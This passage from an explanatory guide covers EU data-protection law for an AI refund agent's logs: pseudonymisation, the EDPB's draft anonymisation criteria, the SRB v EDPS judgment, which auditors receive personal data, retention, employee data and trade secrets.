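Pseudonymised data, by contrast, can be attributed to a person only with additional information, such as a key, that is kept separately and protected. Replacing the customer's name in case 7 with a code pseudonymises the record for the retailer, because the retailer can still look up the code.

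The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains the test in detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft treats people as identified if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without a name. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but not necessarily zero. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 30 October 2026.

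The draft has three criteria. Data that meets all of them can count as anonymous:

| Criterion | What it requires | Refund log |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | no unique combination of values belongs to one person | the original fails, because every amount is different |
| No Linkage | nobody can match the records with other data on the same people | the original fails, because the bank has the same amounts |
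| No Inference | nobody can deduce something meaningful about a particular person from that person's data | a total can fail, if subtracting another total reveals one refund |

Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous. The export of comparison facts fails the first criterion because cases 8 and 10 are unique, so the retailer must ask whether anyone likely to obtain the export could tell whose cases they are. A colleague who knows about the refusal in case 10 could identify that case, but this matters only if the colleague is reasonably likely to see the export. Measures of uniqueness in process mining assume that the attacker has the log. The legal test can therefore be easier to pass, but the retailer must also consider leaks and hackers.

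For the third criterion, the EDPB suggests comparing what someone can infer from two versions of the data, one made with a person's records and one without. Differential privacy limits this difference. But the EDPB counts everything known to relate to one individual as a single record, so differential privacy may have to protect each customer rather than each refund request.

### The judgment on pseudonymised data

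In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a case involving an audit firm, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what happens when a company sends pseudonymised data to someone else but keeps the key.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants and sent 1,104 of the comments, without names, to the audit and advisory firm Deloitte. Each had a random code that only the SRB could connect to its author. The codes were for auditing, so that the SRB could later prove it had considered every comment.

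Several participants complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands. A lower court sided with the SRB, and the Supervisor appealed.

The Court of Justice rejected the Supervisor's view that pseudonymised data is always personal data for everyone. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the people who wrote them in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The case was about the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets these in line with the GDPR.

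The SRB still lost on the main point of the appeal. An organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when it collects the data, and at that moment the comments were personal data for the SRB. Whether Deloitte could later identify the people who wrote them made no difference. The press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) adds that the lower court has to reconsider the case. Under this duty, the retailer has to tell customers that an auditor may receive data about their refunds, even if the auditor could never identify them.

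Under the judgment, if a recipient may pass pseudonymised data to a third party who could identify people, the data counts as personal for that transfer and for the third party's use of it.

The law could still change, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed revising the GDPR's definition of personal data in response to the judgment. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) describes a February 2026 draft in which the member states' negotiators removed the revision. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a 21 May version also left it out, and the proposal was still before the Council in June. This bill is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties.

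### An auditor who receives scoped pseudonyms

Suppose the retailer sends an auditor the refund log with a new customer pseudonym for every run and keeps the master key. Whether this is personal data for the auditor depends on the auditor's role and on what else the auditor can see. These are the likely answers under the judgment and the EDPB draft:

| Auditor | Personal data for the auditor? | Reason |
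|---|---|---|
| the retailer's internal audit department | yes | the same company holds the key |
| an outside firm that processes the log on the retailer's behalf | yes | the retailer's point of view decides |
| an independent firm with only comparison facts and scoped pseudonyms | possibly not | no key and little to match |
| the same firm, with amounts and an itemised bank statement | yes | it can match amounts with names |
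| the same firm, with a right to see original traces | probably | it can obtain the identities |
| an authority that can demand the original log | yes | the law gives it the means |

The second row is open to argument. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis on the retailer's behalf, and treats the records as personal data for both companies. When a research institute receives hospital data and decides for itself how to use it, whether the data is personal is judged from the institute's point of view. An audit firm can resemble either the agency or the institute, since the client pays it but shouldn't control its methods. Deloitte had a contract with the SRB, and the Court still considered whether Deloitte itself could identify the people behind the data.

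The fourth and fifth rows create a difficulty for audits, because the bank statements and original traces that help an auditor find and explain violations also make customers easier to identify. The retailer can reduce the problem by giving the auditor the bank's total instead of a list, or by having one team test the export and another read the originals on site. Separate teams at one firm may still be able to share what they know, so the separation has to work in practice.

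An auditor's promise not to identify anyone isn't enough to make a log anonymous. According to the EDPB, people can generally be expected to follow a ban in law, but a ban in a contract can only support technical measures. Anonymity also depends on what help the auditor could get. In one of the EDPB's examples, data is not anonymous for a business partner that can't identify people itself but could easily hire a firm that can. The tests on redacted interviews showed that AI agents make such help cheaper, and the EDPB expects them to reduce the time and cost further.

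If one customer in the export is identifiable, the GDPR applies to every record unless the retailer separates the personal records from the anonymous ones. A log of 10,000 harmless refunds would therefore count as personal data if it included the message about the shop opening in Trieste and a reader could work out who wrote it.

Treating the export as personal data from the start would be safer for most audits. The auditor then needs a legal basis, security measures and a deletion date, but doesn't have to prove that nobody could ever identify a customer. Scoped pseudonyms are still worth using because they limit the harm if the export leaks.

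### Keeping, deleting and protecting the same record

The retailer may need its log to answer a complaint or show that it complied with the law. But the GDPR requires it to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep that data no longer than necessary. The six-month minimum for high-risk systems doesn't cover the retailer's refund agent, and wouldn't justify keeping every prompt for years even if it did. The retailer should set its own period, for example until customers can no longer dispute a refund, and keep the records of a case longer if someone has complained about it.

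Employees also have rights over data about them in the log. The EDPB gives the example of taxi location data, which a company collects to plan routes but which also relates to the drivers because it shows when they take breaks. The 29-minute wait in case 7 likewise relates to the supervisor, even though the log is about refunds. An auditor checking whether approval came before payment needs neither the supervisor's name nor the waiting time. To check whether one supervisor approves everything without reading it, the auditor needs a pseudonym that stays the same across runs, and the retailer should tell its staff about this use. National employment law may add further conditions.

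Trade secrets need separate protection because the GDPR protects people, not firms. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information qualifies if it isn't generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The retailer's 5,000-euro approval limit may well qualify. Sharing it with an auditor needn't end the protection, but sharing it without a confidentiality agreement could weaken the retailer's claim to have taken reasonable steps. The directive doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities.

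These duties are easier to reconcile if the retailer keeps different versions for different purposes:

- The original log stays with a few authorised employees, under a fixed deletion date.
- The auditor receives an export designed for the agreed questions, and deletes it after the audit.
- Totals that pass the test of anonymity can stay available indefinitely, for instance to compare error rates over several years.

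### Why an anonymised copy can't replace the original

An outside auditor can often answer a question from a reduced copy of the log, but an authority that enforces a logging duty needs the events the system recorded. PRETSA made the unchecked payment in case 8 look compliant, so a company that kept only PRETSA's output would have lost the event that Article 12 is meant to preserve. A company under investigation that gave the AI Office such a log as the original could be fined for supplying misleading information.

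The retailer also needs the original log to correct the agent's mistakes. If the agent underpaid a customer, the retailer has to identify that customer, which it can't do from an anonymous record. The SRB kept the link between codes and names for a similar reason, so that it could prove in court what it had done with each comment.

Making an anonymised copy doesn't fulfil the duty to delete either. The EDPB counts a copy as anonymised even if the original still exists, but for as long as it keeps the original, the retailer still holds personal data and must protect it under the GDPR. Once the retention period ends, the retailer must delete the traces, the key to the pseudonyms and any backups, and then check whether the remaining copy is anonymous for the retailer too.
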